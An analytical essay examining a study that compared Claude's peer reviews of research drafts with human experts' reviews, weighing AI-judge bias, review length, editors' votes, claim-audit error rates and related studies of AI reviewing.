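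The ratings are more informative than the lack of wins. Claude's reviews were rated two to three points higher than the human reviews. If AI style had accounted for even one of those points, the human reviews should have gained about a point when Claude rewrote them, but their ratings did not rise.

If Claude weakened the experts' arguments while polishing their prose, the loss could have hidden a gain from style. But the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly, and for style to explain the whole lead, the rewriting would have to damage the content enough to lower scores by more than two points. Anyone who compared a few of the rewritten reviews with the originals would notice that much damage.

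A more sensitive test would have the judge choose between each human review and its rewritten version. The arguments would be identical, so a judge with no preference for AI style should pick the rewritten one about half the time. This might reveal a preference too small to show up in the ratings. But a preference that small could change the outcome only when two reviews were nearly equal, and hardly any pairs in this study were.

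So the rewriting test is good evidence that Claude's prose style didn't decide the result. It is weaker evidence that the organisation of the reviews didn't, because that depends on how freely Claude rearranged the experts' points. The tuned prompt had told Claude to put the most important problems first, whereas a human review with its main objection on the second page might still have had it there after rewriting. But if GPT-5.5 rewarded reviews for putting the important problems first, it was rewarding something useful to authors.

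### Length

Only 44 of the 134 pairs contain reviews of similar length. In most of the others, Claude's review was presumably the longer one.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) helps show how much length can sway an AI judge. The experiment used 50 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR and 31 published in the journal *Nature Communications*, all in the versions the original reviewers had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 4 each reviewed the papers. GPT-5, a predecessor of the Harvard study's judge, then read each manuscript with one review at a time and gave the review an overall rating from 1 to 7.

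| Reviewer | Average words, ICLR | Rating, ICLR | Average words, *Nature Communications* | Rating, *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,447 | 6.7 | 1,306 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 | 2,579 | 5.8 | 913 | 5.9 |
| Llama 4 | 1,893 | 3.5 | 992 | 3.0 |
| Human | 454 | 3.5 | 550 | 4.6 |

The longest reviews got the highest ratings, but length can't be the whole explanation. For *Nature Communications*, Llama's reviews were a little longer than Qwen's and nearly twice as long as the human ones, yet GPT-5 rated them lowest. It rated the human reviews 1.6 points higher than Llama's, which is also evidence against a general bias towards AI writing.

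GPT-5 penalised long-winded reviews, but only slightly. It rated five qualities from 1 to 5, and conciseness was the only one on which human reviews scored higher than those of all three models. GPT-5's own ICLR reviews were more than seven times as long as the human ones, but scored 4.0 for conciseness, compared with 4.4 for the human reviews.

A long review can also be better because it has room for more points. GPT-5's reviews raised a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in the human reviews. GPT-5 found more of the weaknesses mentioned by human reviewers than another human reviewer did, but the two did about equally well when Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of concerns. GPT-5's advantage therefore came mostly from raising more concerns. An author might welcome the extra coverage or resent having to read 36 comments, but reading fatigue doesn't affect an AI judge.

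In the Harvard study, Claude won all 44 pairs in which the reviews were of similar length, according to 新智元. By the rule of three, that is compatible with GPT-5.5 preferring the human review in up to about 7% of such pairs, so the result is less precise than the main one but still very lopsided. It was probably also a hard test for Claude, because these 44 human reviews are likely to be better than average. An expert who writes as much as an AI model has usually taken more trouble than one who writes only the minimum.

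The test makes it very unlikely that GPT-5.5 was rewarding length, but it could still have been rewarding the number of points. A thousand-word review can hold five objections, each with its reasons, or twenty brief ones, and a judge that favours a larger number of points would choose the second review even if the first were more helpful. King and Worthington could check this by comparing equal numbers of comments from each review, as Fichtl and colleagues did.

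### Fluent but generic comments

King and Worthington's other reason for distrusting an AI judge comes from Fichtl and colleagues, who conclude that overall quality scores can make AI reviews look better than they are. The clearest case is Qwen, whose reviews were slightly less specific, by one measure, than the human reviews of the same ICLR papers. Qwen also gave accepted and rejected papers almost the same average score, while human reviewers scored the accepted ones 1.53 points higher. GPT-5 still rated Qwen's reviews 5.8 and the human ones 3.5.

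That doesn't prove that GPT-5 was wrong. A reviewer can be bad at scoring papers and still give useful comments, and no person rated the reviews, because Fichtl and colleagues couldn't afford to have experts do it. But the ratings give some reason for suspicion. GPT-5 gave all 81 of its own reviews full marks on four of the five qualities, which suggests that either the reviews were extraordinarily consistent or GPT-5 didn't judge them carefully. GPT-5.5 was less extreme, giving Claude an average of 8.7 out of 10.

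Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt. Their benchmark is meant to show whether models engage with a manuscript or "merely produce review-looking text", and it measures a review's specificity, style and way of engaging with the paper.

It is unclear how far this applies to Claude Opus 4.8. Not all the models that Fichtl and colleagues tested had this problem. GPT-5's reviews were more specific than the human ones and referred more often to particular figures, tables and sections. Opus 4.8 is newer than all three models they tested, and the tuned prompt told it not to pad its reviews, so its comments were probably less vague than Qwen's.

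King and Worthington repeated the overall comparison, this time giving GPT-5.5 the manuscript as well. Dolan reports that the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs and the human review won none. If Claude had been winning with objections that sounded good but proved unfounded when checked against the paper, it should have lost some of those pairs.

This test deserves limited weight because a judge that has the manuscript doesn't necessarily check each comment against it. In the experiment by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 always had the full manuscript, yet it rated Qwen's ICLR reviews 4.4 out of 5 for how well evidence supported them, compared with 2.5 for the human reviews. King and Worthington's separate claim audit is a better test of the reviews' accuracy because it checked individual statements against the manuscript.

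The second reason also applies to the claim audit. Generic comments are usually true. "The authors should say more about whether the findings apply in other countries" is a fair remark about thousands of social science papers, and nothing in the manuscript will contradict it. A reviewer could fill two pages with such remarks and make no false claims. Checking for errors deals with comments that are poorly grounded in the paper but not with those that are merely generic, although King and Worthington offer the audit as their answer to both.

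A direct test would be easy to run. The researchers could take each comment out of its review and ask a judge, preferably a person, which of several similar papers it was about. Specific comments would be easier to match to their papers than generic ones. If Claude's comments were at least as easy to match as the experts', that would largely answer this objection.

### Shared habits of thought

Li argues that an AI is the wrong kind of judge because AI models think alike. He cites Baumann and colleagues (2026), who report a "hivemind" effect in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, where AI reviews resemble one another even when they are about different papers. One of their measures is how often the reviews reuse the same sequences of words. Reviews can share much of their wording and still make different objections, so that measure alone can't establish that the models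 have the same opinions.

Li's argument also depends on a separate claim, that an AI judge rewards comments because it would have made them itself. Baumann and colleagues' result concerns similarity between AI reviews, which does not by itself show that the Harvard study's AI judge was biased. The claim is plausible, and people who assess each other's work probably do the same.

Fichtl and colleagues provide evidence that the similarity between models goes beyond wording. Models from three companies seem to structure their criticisms in much the same way. GPT-5 proposed an action for 100% of the weaknesses it identified, Llama for 98% and Qwen for 97%, compared with 69% for human reviewers. The models also suggested additional experiments or analyses more often, while people were more likely to ask for a clarification or a change to the text.

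If GPT-5.5 applies the same idea, it will tend to treat a comment without a proposed remedy as incomplete. This is often reasonable for a review meant to improve a draft, since most authors want to know what to do about a problem. But another analysis may take a month and change nothing, and sometimes the best advice is to cut a section or explain a sentence.

The rewriting test can't detect this kind of agreement. Suppose a researcher submits a draft reporting that trust in the courts fell sharply after 2014, based on a yearly survey. An expert who has used the survey writes that its organisers reworded the question that year, so the fall may not be real. Without this information, Claude recommends separate results for each age group, a correction for multiple tests and a longer discussion of causes. The expert's single remark matters more than all of these suggestions because it might invalidate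 the paper's main finding. But if GPT-5.5 also lacks the information, it may treat the remark as an unsupported assertion and prefer Claude's longer list of sensible suggestions. Rewriting the remark in Claude's style would still leave only one remark, and adding the manuscript wouldn't help unless the manuscript mentioned the new wording.

In their remaining check on the judge, King and Worthington swapped Claude's and GPT's roles as reviewer and judge. 新智元 reports that across 416 comparisons, the AI reviews won more than 90% of the time whichever model judged, and the human review nearly always ranked last of the five reviews compared. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on a quirk of GPT-5.5 or of Claude's reviews. "More than 90%" may allow for a few human wins or undecided comparisons, which would make this result slightly less one-sided than the main one.

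But swapping the models' roles only helps with preferences that differ between them. If both favour reviews with more suggestions, or both lack the same specialist knowledge, they will make the same mistake in either role. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* supports this point, since it describes a preference that the models share.

The risk that two models share a mistake is greater in some review areas than in others. A review that never mentions the figures is worse on figures by almost anyone's standard, and one that points the author to relevant earlier work is better on sources. Good advice on theory or framing is harder to define, so two models could more easily agree on something that experts would reject. Claude's win rate was 92% in both of those areas, but that result depends more heavily on GPT-5.5 having good judgment.

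Settling whether the AI judge favoured AI writing requires people who know the subject. More AI judges are unlikely to settle it, particularly if their makers trained them on similar text and in similar ways. The three former editors supply some human judgment, though they read the reviews without the papers. Authors know their own papers best, and rapidPeer already sends them a questionnaire a week after each review. It could send future authors a human review and an AI review, both unlabelled, and ask which comments they intend to act on.

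## What three former journal editors preferred

King and Worthington also had three former editors of leading journals compare the reviews in ten of the 134 pairs, drawn at random. According to Dolan, the editors worked independently in a web interface that showed the two reviews side by side. Turner adds that they did not know one review in each pair came from an AI model. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments.

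The editors worked under nearly the same conditions as GPT-5.5. Jones reports that both used rapidPeer's criteria and made the overall choice without the manuscript, so the test is a useful check on the AI judge. If GPT-5.5 had preferred Claude's reviews only because of a taste that AI models share, the three editors should have split their votes or favoured the experts.

The shared criteria concern advice to authors, which also limits what we can conclude from the votes. The three editors could have preferred Claude's reviews as advice and still wanted a human report before accepting a paper.

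Some academics reject AI reviewing on principle, so it was sensible not to tell the editors that AI was involved. They may have guessed anyway. They probably saw Claude's tuned reviews, since the same chart shows their votes and the results for those reviews. The tuned prompt required a link for every work cited, and few human reviewers supply links, so any left in the text would have been a clue. But an editor who recognised the AI review was probably more likely to mark it down than to favour it.

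### What 26 out of 30 supports

If the 30 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the editors' 87% preference for the AI reviews would run from about 70% to 95%. Editors with no preference would pick the AI review at least 26 times in only about one in 34,000 such tests.

The judgments weren't independent, however, because all three editors read the same ten pairs. If Claude reviewed one paper unusually well, that single review could have won three votes. Thirty different pairs would have given more information about the papers, but the researchers couldn't have checked whether the editors agreed.

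新智元 reports that one editor never chose a human review. The other two must therefore have cast all four votes for the human experts. It is unsurprising that one editor cast none, because if the four votes had fallen at random among the 30 judgments, at least one of the three editors would have had none about half the time.

The outlet also reports that the editors agreed with one another 80% of the time. This could be the average agreement between two editors, or the share of pairs on which all three agreed. Each reading, combined with the other figures, allows only one division of the votes:

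| Editors choosing the AI review | Number of pairs, if 80% is the average for two editors | Number of pairs, if all three agreed on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 7 | 8 |
| Two | 2 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 2 |

The AI review therefore won a majority of the editors in either eight or nine of the ten pairs. Because the editors judged the same pairs, a cautious analysis would count each pair once, by its majority. Nine wins out of ten give an interval of roughly 60% to 98%, and eight give 49% to 94%. This is too cautious, since three opinions on a pair are more informative than one, but it shows how imprecise an estimate from ten pairs is. The test makes it likely that people like these editors would usually prefer Claude's reviews, but it can't show whether they would do so two times in three or nine times in ten.

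Three editors are also too few to show how much editors differ. A fourth, from another discipline or with less patience for long reports, might have chosen the human review half the time.

The editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%) because GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in all ten pairs, and the editors chose it 26 times out of 30. 新智元 finds the gap telling, but a judge that always picked the AI review without reading either one would also have scored 87%. Two editors disagree when only one of them picks the human review. If each picked the AI review 87% of the time regardless of what the reviews contained, they would agree in about 77% of cases, which is close to the 80% reported.

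The editors probably preferred the human reviews more often than GPT-5.5 would. GPT-5.5's record in the tuned condition is consistent with it preferring the human review in at most about 2.3% of pairs. At that rate, the editors would have cast four or more votes for human reviews only about once in 200 such tests, assuming the votes were independent. Similarly, in the experiments on product descriptions, people were less drawn to AI-written text than models were.

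Some of the difference may be noise. GPT-5.5 compared each pair a second time in reverse order, but each editor judged a pair only once, so a hasty choice counted as a vote. In at least one pair, two of the three editors chose the human review, which careless voting is less likely to explain. Reading that pair closely could be more informative than another hundred comparisons by GPT-5.5, because it might reveal something that experienced readers value but the AI judge's choices don't reflect.

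The test also doesn't show why the editors liked Claude's reviews. People can be impressed by length and polish too. King and Worthington checked for the effects of length and style only with AI judges, and ten pairs are too few to repeat the length check with the editors. Only 44 of the 134 pairs were similar in length, so a random ten would include about three of them.

### Judging without the manuscript

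EconoTimes notes that the editors had not read the papers. Li considers this a serious flaw, arguing that people can't truly assess a review's scientific depth unless they have read the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers.

In an invented example, a draft compares counties on either side of a state border to estimate how a minimum wage rise affects employment. One review warns that workers can commute across the border, so the rise may have affected both groups. An editor who has only the review can see that the comment is specific and sensible, but cannot tell whether it is correct or how much it matters. The authors may already have excluded places within commuting distance, in which case the reviewer has misread the draft. Commuting may be so rare there that the point deserves only a footnote. Or half the workforce may cross the border every day, and the paper's main result may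 be wrong.

The editors could learn a good deal about each draft from its two detailed reviews. If the expert had found a fatal problem that Claude missed, the editors would have seen it in one review and not the other. They were also experienced in reading reports on papers they knew less well than the reviewers did. But unlike editors at a journal, they could not open the manuscript when two reports conflicted.

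GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI reviews when it had the manuscripts. That is relevant evidence, but it is poor support for the editors' votes. People were asked to judge the reviews so that readers could know whether to trust GPT-5.5, and using its preference to support the votes requires trusting it on the matter the editors couldn't check.

The claim audit is a better reply because it found more errors in the human reviews. If confident but false comments had often misled the editors, those comments would more likely have come from the human experts. But the audit doesn't settle whether the comments were important. A review can be entirely accurate but mostly about minor points, and a reader without the manuscript will have trouble noticing.

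Li's objection therefore weakens the editors' test but doesn't reverse its result. It gives a reason to think the editors missed some differences between the reviews, but no reason to think most of them favoured the human experts.

### Judging outside one's field

Erz reports strong indications that the editors were not experts on the papers' subjects and may have lacked the context to compare the reviews properly, a point he takes from a Bluesky post by Per Engzell. He lists other flaws in the study, but he mainly disagrees with what he takes it to imply, that people need not review papers if AI can do it more efficiently. He considers AI models excellent at reviewing and has used them on his own drafts for a few years.

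The point about expertise is almost certainly right for some of the pairs, because King and Worthington drew them at random from a service that covers many disciplines, and no three people could be specialists in every field sampled.

The editors' lack of expertise in the field probably hurt the human reviewers more than Claude. A specialist immediately sees the value of a remark that draws on knowledge of the field, but an outsider may see it as just another comment, perhaps an abrupt one, next to a review that explains everything at length.

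The effect would have to be large to change the outcome. To bring the vote for the AI reviews down to 15 out of 30, specialists would have to reverse 11 of the editors' 26 choices for the AI review and agree with all four of their choices for the human one. Some reversals are plausible, but 11 would mean that the editors were wrong in more than 40% of the cases where they preferred Claude's review.

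Editors of broad journals also have to weigh reports on subjects outside their specialities, so the three were doing something close to their former job. That experience makes them reasonable judges of whether a review looks useful to an experienced editor, but not of whether it contains the best available advice on, say, a formal model of bargaining.

### Who is fit to judge a review

Both objections concern what the editors could see. Other judges would have seen more in some respects and less in others.

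| Judge | Can see | May miss | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor with only the reviews | Whether comments are clear, specific and well argued | Whether they are true and matter to this paper | Towards thorough, polished reviews |
| The paper's author | Whether a comment is new to the author and practical to act on | Mistakes in the author's own assumptions | Towards praise and less work |
| Specialist who has read the paper | Whether a comment is true and important, and what both reviews overlooked | What the author has already tried | Towards the specialist's own methods and theories |
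| AI model with the manuscript | Whether the text supports or contradicts a comment | Specialist knowledge missing from the manuscript and its training data | Towards comments an AI model would make |

The AI model's main advantage is that it can judge every pair several times at little cost. It is least reliable when the reviewer is also an AI model. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI reviewers of the same paper agree with each other too much, and a judge with the same tendencies is likely to miss whatever the AI reviewer missed.

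Authors know which comments they have already considered and which suggestions they could carry out with their data. Li searched for evaluations of AI reviews with the help of Claude and Gemini and found about 20, only a handful of which used authors or reviewers as judges. He acknowledges the worry that authors will simply choose the review that asks them to do less, but argues that a long review that misses the central scientific issues is far worse for an author than a demanding one that finds them.

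That answer is only partly convincing, since an author may not want anyone to find the central issue. But a wish for less work would bias authors towards human reviews, which tend to ask for less. Fichtl and colleagues found that people propose an action for fewer of their criticisms than AI models do. If authors still preferred the AI reviews, that bias couldn't explain it. If they preferred the human ones, it would be hard to tell whether they had recognised better advice or wanted less work.

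The temptation should also be weaker before submission, when authors are free to ignore comments. Li is mainly concerned about journals, where authors have to answer every point. He describes an AI model producing more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing, and imagines the authors' despair at having to respond to each. Someone with an unsubmitted draft can pick out the five useful ones. According to Turner, the journal editor Paul Bloom gave Claude a paper he had already submitted, and it recommended rejection and asked for two more studies. Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. One author's reaction proves little, but it shows that an author can value a review that asks for a lot of work.

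Authors are less reliable when the problem is something they firmly believe. A researcher who has misunderstood a statistical method will probably think the reviewer who points this out is confused.

A specialist who has read the paper would avoid most of these difficulties and would be the best single judge of whether Claude's reviews contain better advice. But King and Worthington list self-serving conduct and bias over methods among the faults of human reviewers, and specialists could show the same faults when comparing reviews. Two specialists might also disagree about which objection matters most, so at least two would need to judge each pair of reviews.

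rapidPeer is unusually well placed to run such a test, because finding and paying experts on a particular draft is what it does. At the $500 per submission that WashU quoted in 2023, two specialists for each of 30 different pairs would cost about $30,000. They could read the manuscript first and write down its main problems, and only then see the two unlabelled reviews. That order would keep either review from shaping their view of the paper, and their notes would show whether Claude or the human expert had found the problems that mattered.

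## How many of the reviews' claims were wrong

GPT-5.5 and the three editors compared whole reviews. For the claim audit, King and Worthington had an AI model check individual statements in the human reviews and Claude's matched reviews against the manuscript.

### The procedure

According to 新智元, the researchers split each review into separate statements about the paper and hid which review each one came from. A model then checked each statement against the manuscript. It could mark a statement wrong only if the manuscript contained direct evidence against it, for example if a reviewer complained that the paper had no robustness checks but Section 5 reported some. EconoTimes reports that statements the manuscript could not settle counted toward the total but not as errors.

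Suppose a draft finds that voter turnout rose in towns that opened a public library. It follows 60 towns over ten years, and Section 5 repeats the analysis without the five largest. An invented review comment makes three statements about it:

| Statement in the review | What the manuscript contains | Verdict | Counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors follow 60 towns over ten years | The same figures | Correct | No |
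| They never check whether a few large towns drive the result | That check, in Section 5 | Wrong | Yes |
| Several towns moved their polling stations in the year the library opened | Nothing about polling stations | Unverifiable | No |

The comment has an error rate of one in three. If the auditors excluded unverifiable statements, which can't be checked against the manuscript, the rate would be one in two. Including them in the total makes a reviewer who writes many of them look more accurate.

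Unverifiable statements can't plausibly explain Claude's lower error rate. Even if every statement by the human reviewers could be checked against the manuscripts, about 680 of the 1,039 verdicts on Claude's statements would have to be "unverifiable" before its error rate among the rest reached the human rate.

### The error rates

| | Human reviews | Claude's matched reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 956 | 1,039 |
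| Judged wrong | 152 | 57 |
| Error rate | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Reviews with at least one error | 64.2% | 37.1% |

Claude's error rate was therefore about 35% of the human rate, which the paper rounds to a third. The difference was less than one wrong statement per review, with an average of 1.1 in human reviews and 0.4 in Claude's.

The 1,039 assessments cover only 959 distinct claims by Claude. EconoTimes reports both numbers but doesn't explain the difference of 80, which probably comes from the ten papers with two human reviews. The model may have assessed Claude's review of each of these papers twice, once for each human review. Claude's reviews contained nearly eight claims on average, so repeating ten of them would add about 80 assessments. The repetition hardly affects the error rate, which would be 5.9% (57 out of 959) even if all 57 errors were distinct.

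The audit took an average of 7.7 statements from each of Claude's reviews and 7.1 from each human review, so Claude's low error rate did not come from saying less about the papers. These counts would be weaker evidence of that if the researchers had limited how many statements they took from each review.

The human errors were spread widely among the reviewers, who were paid and told to read the entire paper, so a few careless experts can't explain the human rate either. If every human statement had had the same 15.9% chance of being wrong, about 71% of the human reviews would have contained at least one error. The actual share was only a little lower, at 64%.

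One likely reason is that people write reviews partly from memory. To say correctly that a paper never does something, a reviewer has to remember the whole paper. Claude had the full text available while it wrote.

### Using a model as the checker

A model decided which claims were wrong, so the error rates depend on how accurately it read the manuscripts. According to 新智元, the researchers tested the model in two ways. People rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly marked a statement by Claude as false. The researchers also planted 258 false statements, made by changing a few words to reverse the meaning. The model caught all of them and accepted an equal number of true statements.

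The human error rate would fall to Claude's only if about 100 of the 152 errors attributed to human reviewers were false accusations, and the recheck found none against them.

The planted statements were probably easier to judge than real mistakes, though. A reversed sentence contradicts an explicit statement in the paper, while noticing a real misreading may require comparing a table with a footnote four pages later. A checker might also misread a passage the same way Claude did. Suppose a survey codes trust so that lower numbers mean more trust, and Claude takes a falling line on a chart for falling trust. A model that makes the same mistake will approve Claude's statement. Only the human recheck could catch such errors, and it covered 90 of nearly 2,000 verdicts.

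Hiding the source of each statement helps prevent favouritism, but taking statements out of context may have counted against the human reviewers. A person who writes "the authors don't discuss migration" often means that they don't discuss it enough. If the paper has one sentence on migration, the statement is literally false, though the paper's author would understand the complaint. A model is perhaps more likely to write that the discussion is brief, which is true. Some of the 152 errors may therefore be loose writing rather than misreading. The researchers could find out how many by asking the papers' authors whether the disputed statements show that the reviewer had misunderstood.

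Some of Claude's inaccuracies may also have gone uncounted because the definition of "wrong" was strict. Dolan mentions an analysis of research summaries in which chatbots often stated findings more broadly than experts did. The same could happen in reviews, though reviewing is a different task. For example, a checker looking for direct counter-evidence might not object if Claude wrote that the library paper shows libraries raise turnout, when the authors claim this only for small towns in one country.

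### Fabricated sources

King and Worthington report no fabricated sources, which language models have been known to cite. Their evidence comes from the tuned reviews, which cited 651 works with a DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article, or the equivalent code from the preprint server arXiv. The researchers looked up all 651 in databases and found that every one existed, 新智元 reports. They also checked whether a sample of the cited works were relevant to the points Claude was making, and found that they were in 99 of the 100 cases they could judge.

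None of the 651 references was found to be fabricated, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. With roughly five such references per review, that would be at most about one invented source in every 40 reviews. An author who follows the links would quickly find an invented source.

The check leaves out works without either code, including many social science books and government reports. It is also weak evidence about models working without a search tool. The tuned prompt's citation rules already made invented references unlikely, and the risk is much greater in the matched condition, where Claude had to cite from memory.

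The claim audit didn't cover the tuned reviews, so an author who uses the tuned prompt has good evidence that the references exist, but can only assume that the statements about the paper are as accurate as those in the matched reviews. That assumption is reasonable because the same model read the same manuscripts.

### Correct comments and important ones

In the library example, only the statement that the authors follow 60 towns over ten years would count as correct in the audit, and it is useless to them because they already know it. The remark about polling stations could overturn the paper, since a more convenient polling station might have raised turnout by itself, but the reviewer would get no credit for it in the audit. Even the wrong statement has some value, because it shows that a careful reader can miss the check in Section 5.

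An error rate counts every statement equally. A review with eight accurate remarks about wording and table layout would score 0%, while a review with eight remarks, including two mistakes and an objection that saves the authors from a false conclusion, would score 25%. Most authors would prefer the second review, because they know their own paper and can dismiss a false comment in a minute, whereas a serious problem that nobody points out may delay them by a year.

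AI reviews may contain many unimportant comments. Li cites a survey of authors at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26), where every paper sent for full review received an AI review as well as human ones. The authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but named weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and verbosity as the AI reviews' main faults. The survey covered papers from another field and a different system from the study's, which was Claude Opus 4.8 working from rapidPeer's guidelines. But the matched reviews, which were the ones audited, were written without the tuned prompt's instruction to put the two or three most important problems first.

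The audit also can't count the flaws that reviewers missed, because a reviewer makes no statement about a flaw they overlook, even a fatal one. Researchers usually measure this by planting known flaws in papers. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) put one methodological or statistical flaw into each of 200 articles from 20 scientific and medical journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four current AI models reviewed the altered articles. The best found 60.5% of the flaws and the worst 17.0%. Yet the models were often critical, recommending major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles.

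Other evidence is more favourable to AI. In *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a report for the Russian science news site N + 1, Гоменюк (2026) writes that models outperformed people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 99%. The type of paper may explain part of the difference. Clinical trials follow strict conventions for design and reporting, so departures are easier to recognise than flaws specific to one of many fields. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but thinks that looking for planted errors in clinical trials has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences. The same may be true of reviewing political science drafts.

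These results vary too widely for anyone to infer how many serious flaws Claude missed in the rapidPeer drafts, or whether the experts missed more. Planting flaws in those drafts would require new human reviews as well as new AI ones. It would take less work to use the existing reviews. Specialists could list the serious problems that either review of a paper raised, check which were real, and count how many of those the other review missed. The count would not include problems that both reviews missed.

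The third gap is errors that can be recognised only with knowledge from outside the manuscript. A reviewer might say that a statistical method is unreliable with fewer than 100 cases, that an earlier article already reported the same result, or that a government changed its definition of unemployment in 2016. If any of these is false, the manuscript will rarely contain the evidence against it, so the audit will usually mark the statement unverifiable. Such statements are more likely to mislead authors than mistakes about their own text, such as a claim that Section 5 is missing, which they can check at once. Authors who believe a false criticism of their method may spend a month replacing it.

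Both the matched Claude reviews and the human reviews could contain errors of this kind, and their error rates about the manuscript don't show which contain more. Claude may remember more of the literature than an expert but be less reliable on an obscure dataset. Specialists who assessed reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals could use outside knowledge, and they found the AI criticisms correct less often than those of the top human reviewer.

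## What other comparisons of AI and human reviews found

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from reviews of 82 *Nature*-family papers. The scientists held each criticism to a higher standard than the claim audit did. The gap between AI and human reviewers was much smaller than in the Harvard study. Several other comparisons also favour AI less clearly than Harvard's, or favour people.

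### Specialists rating single criticisms

The 82 papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences and appeared in *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the human reviews, and the authors had posted the submitted versions online, so AI models could review the same text the human reviewers had read. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers and could raise up to five criticisms per paper. The models could open supplementary files and code, and could search the web except for the publishers' sites.

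A scientist from the paper's subfield then judged whether each criticism was correct. The scientist rated the significance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2 and, for those with at least some significance, decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column below gives the share of criticisms that were correct, well supported and of the highest significance. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

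| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer on the combined measure even though it was wrong more often, because its correct criticisms tended to be more significant. Claude and Gemini scored too close to the best human reviewer to tell which was better. The scientists rating the criticisms agreed least on significance. When a second scientist rated the criticisms of 27 papers, the two agreed on correctness 86% of the time and on significance 60% of the time.

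The limit of five criticisms probably helped the AI models' percentages, though Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for them. A reviewer limited to five criticisms leaves out the typos, while the human reviewers, who had no limit, averaged nearly nine criticisms each. The scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by the highest-rated humans and 259 times to GPT-5.2's. An author would have got about twice as many first-rate comments from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2, along with more minor ones.

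That may be why the best humans did better when the scientists compared complete reviews. According to the team's own summary, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, GPT-5.2's review was at least as good as the highest-rated human's 48.6% of the time, compared with 32.1% for Claude and 30.3% for Gemini. The best human reviewer beat Claude Opus 4.5 outright about two times in three, whereas at Harvard no human review beat Claude Opus 4.8 in GPT-5.5's overall ranking. The scientists evidently knew which reviews came from AI, since the questionnaire included a question about which AI reviewers matched the humans, and some may have rated the AI reviews lower for that reason.

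The scientists also wrote comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviews into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common, with 54 complaints, was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the result. The specialist replied that the physicists at CERN keep that material in-house and nobody expects them to release it with a paper. Another 46 complaints were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

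In 37 cases the AI review described something as missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5's review of a paper on future air pollution in China criticized it for not correcting for a known bias in climate models, though the paper describes the correction over several lines and gives its equation. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' handling of long material. A model that has opened many files eventually runs out of room, replaces what it has read with a summary, and loses details.

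They also write that human reviewers don't share the 16 weaknesses, which is harder to accept. They asked the scientists about the strengths and weaknesses of the AI reviewers but made no such list for people. The list is a good guide to where AI reviews go wrong, but it can't show that people avoid the same mistakes. King and Worthington's audit suggests that well-paid experts also misreport manuscripts, and more often than Claude does.

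The scientists also praised the AI reviewers, most often for scrutinizing statistics and reading the authors' code. One admitted that they did not regularly check code because it takes so long.

### How often reviewers repeat one another

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism of the same part of it. They paired every comment in one review with every comment in the other and looked for matches using GPT-5.4, which they had tested on 164 human-labelled pairs. They found that 21% of the pairs matched for two AI reviewers, about 3% for two human reviewers, and about 5% for an AI and a human.

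The gap between 21% and 3% overstates the difference between AI and human reviewers because the AI reviews have shorter lists of comments. Two reviews with four comments each make 16 pairs, so if 21% of the pairs match, a little over three of the four comments recur. Two reviews with nine comments each make 81 pairs, so if 3% match, only two or three of the nine recur. By this rough estimate, one AI reviewer repeats about 80% of another's comments, while one person repeats a little over a quarter of another's. (Kim and colleagues' direct figure for people is 25.8%.) The difference is therefore closer to threefold than sevenfold, which is still large.

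AI reviewers resemble human reviewers much less than they resemble each other. A single AI review included 27.1% of the criticisms made by a given human reviewer, almost the same share as a second person's review did. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct. So one AI review adds about as much variety to a set of human reviews as another person's would, but a second and third AI review add much less. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the things the humans did, but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms.

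### What authors and committee members thought

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, where 22,977 papers each received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 a paper. It examined each paper in five stages, for its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. Every AI review was labelled as AI-generated, and none gave a score or a recommendation.

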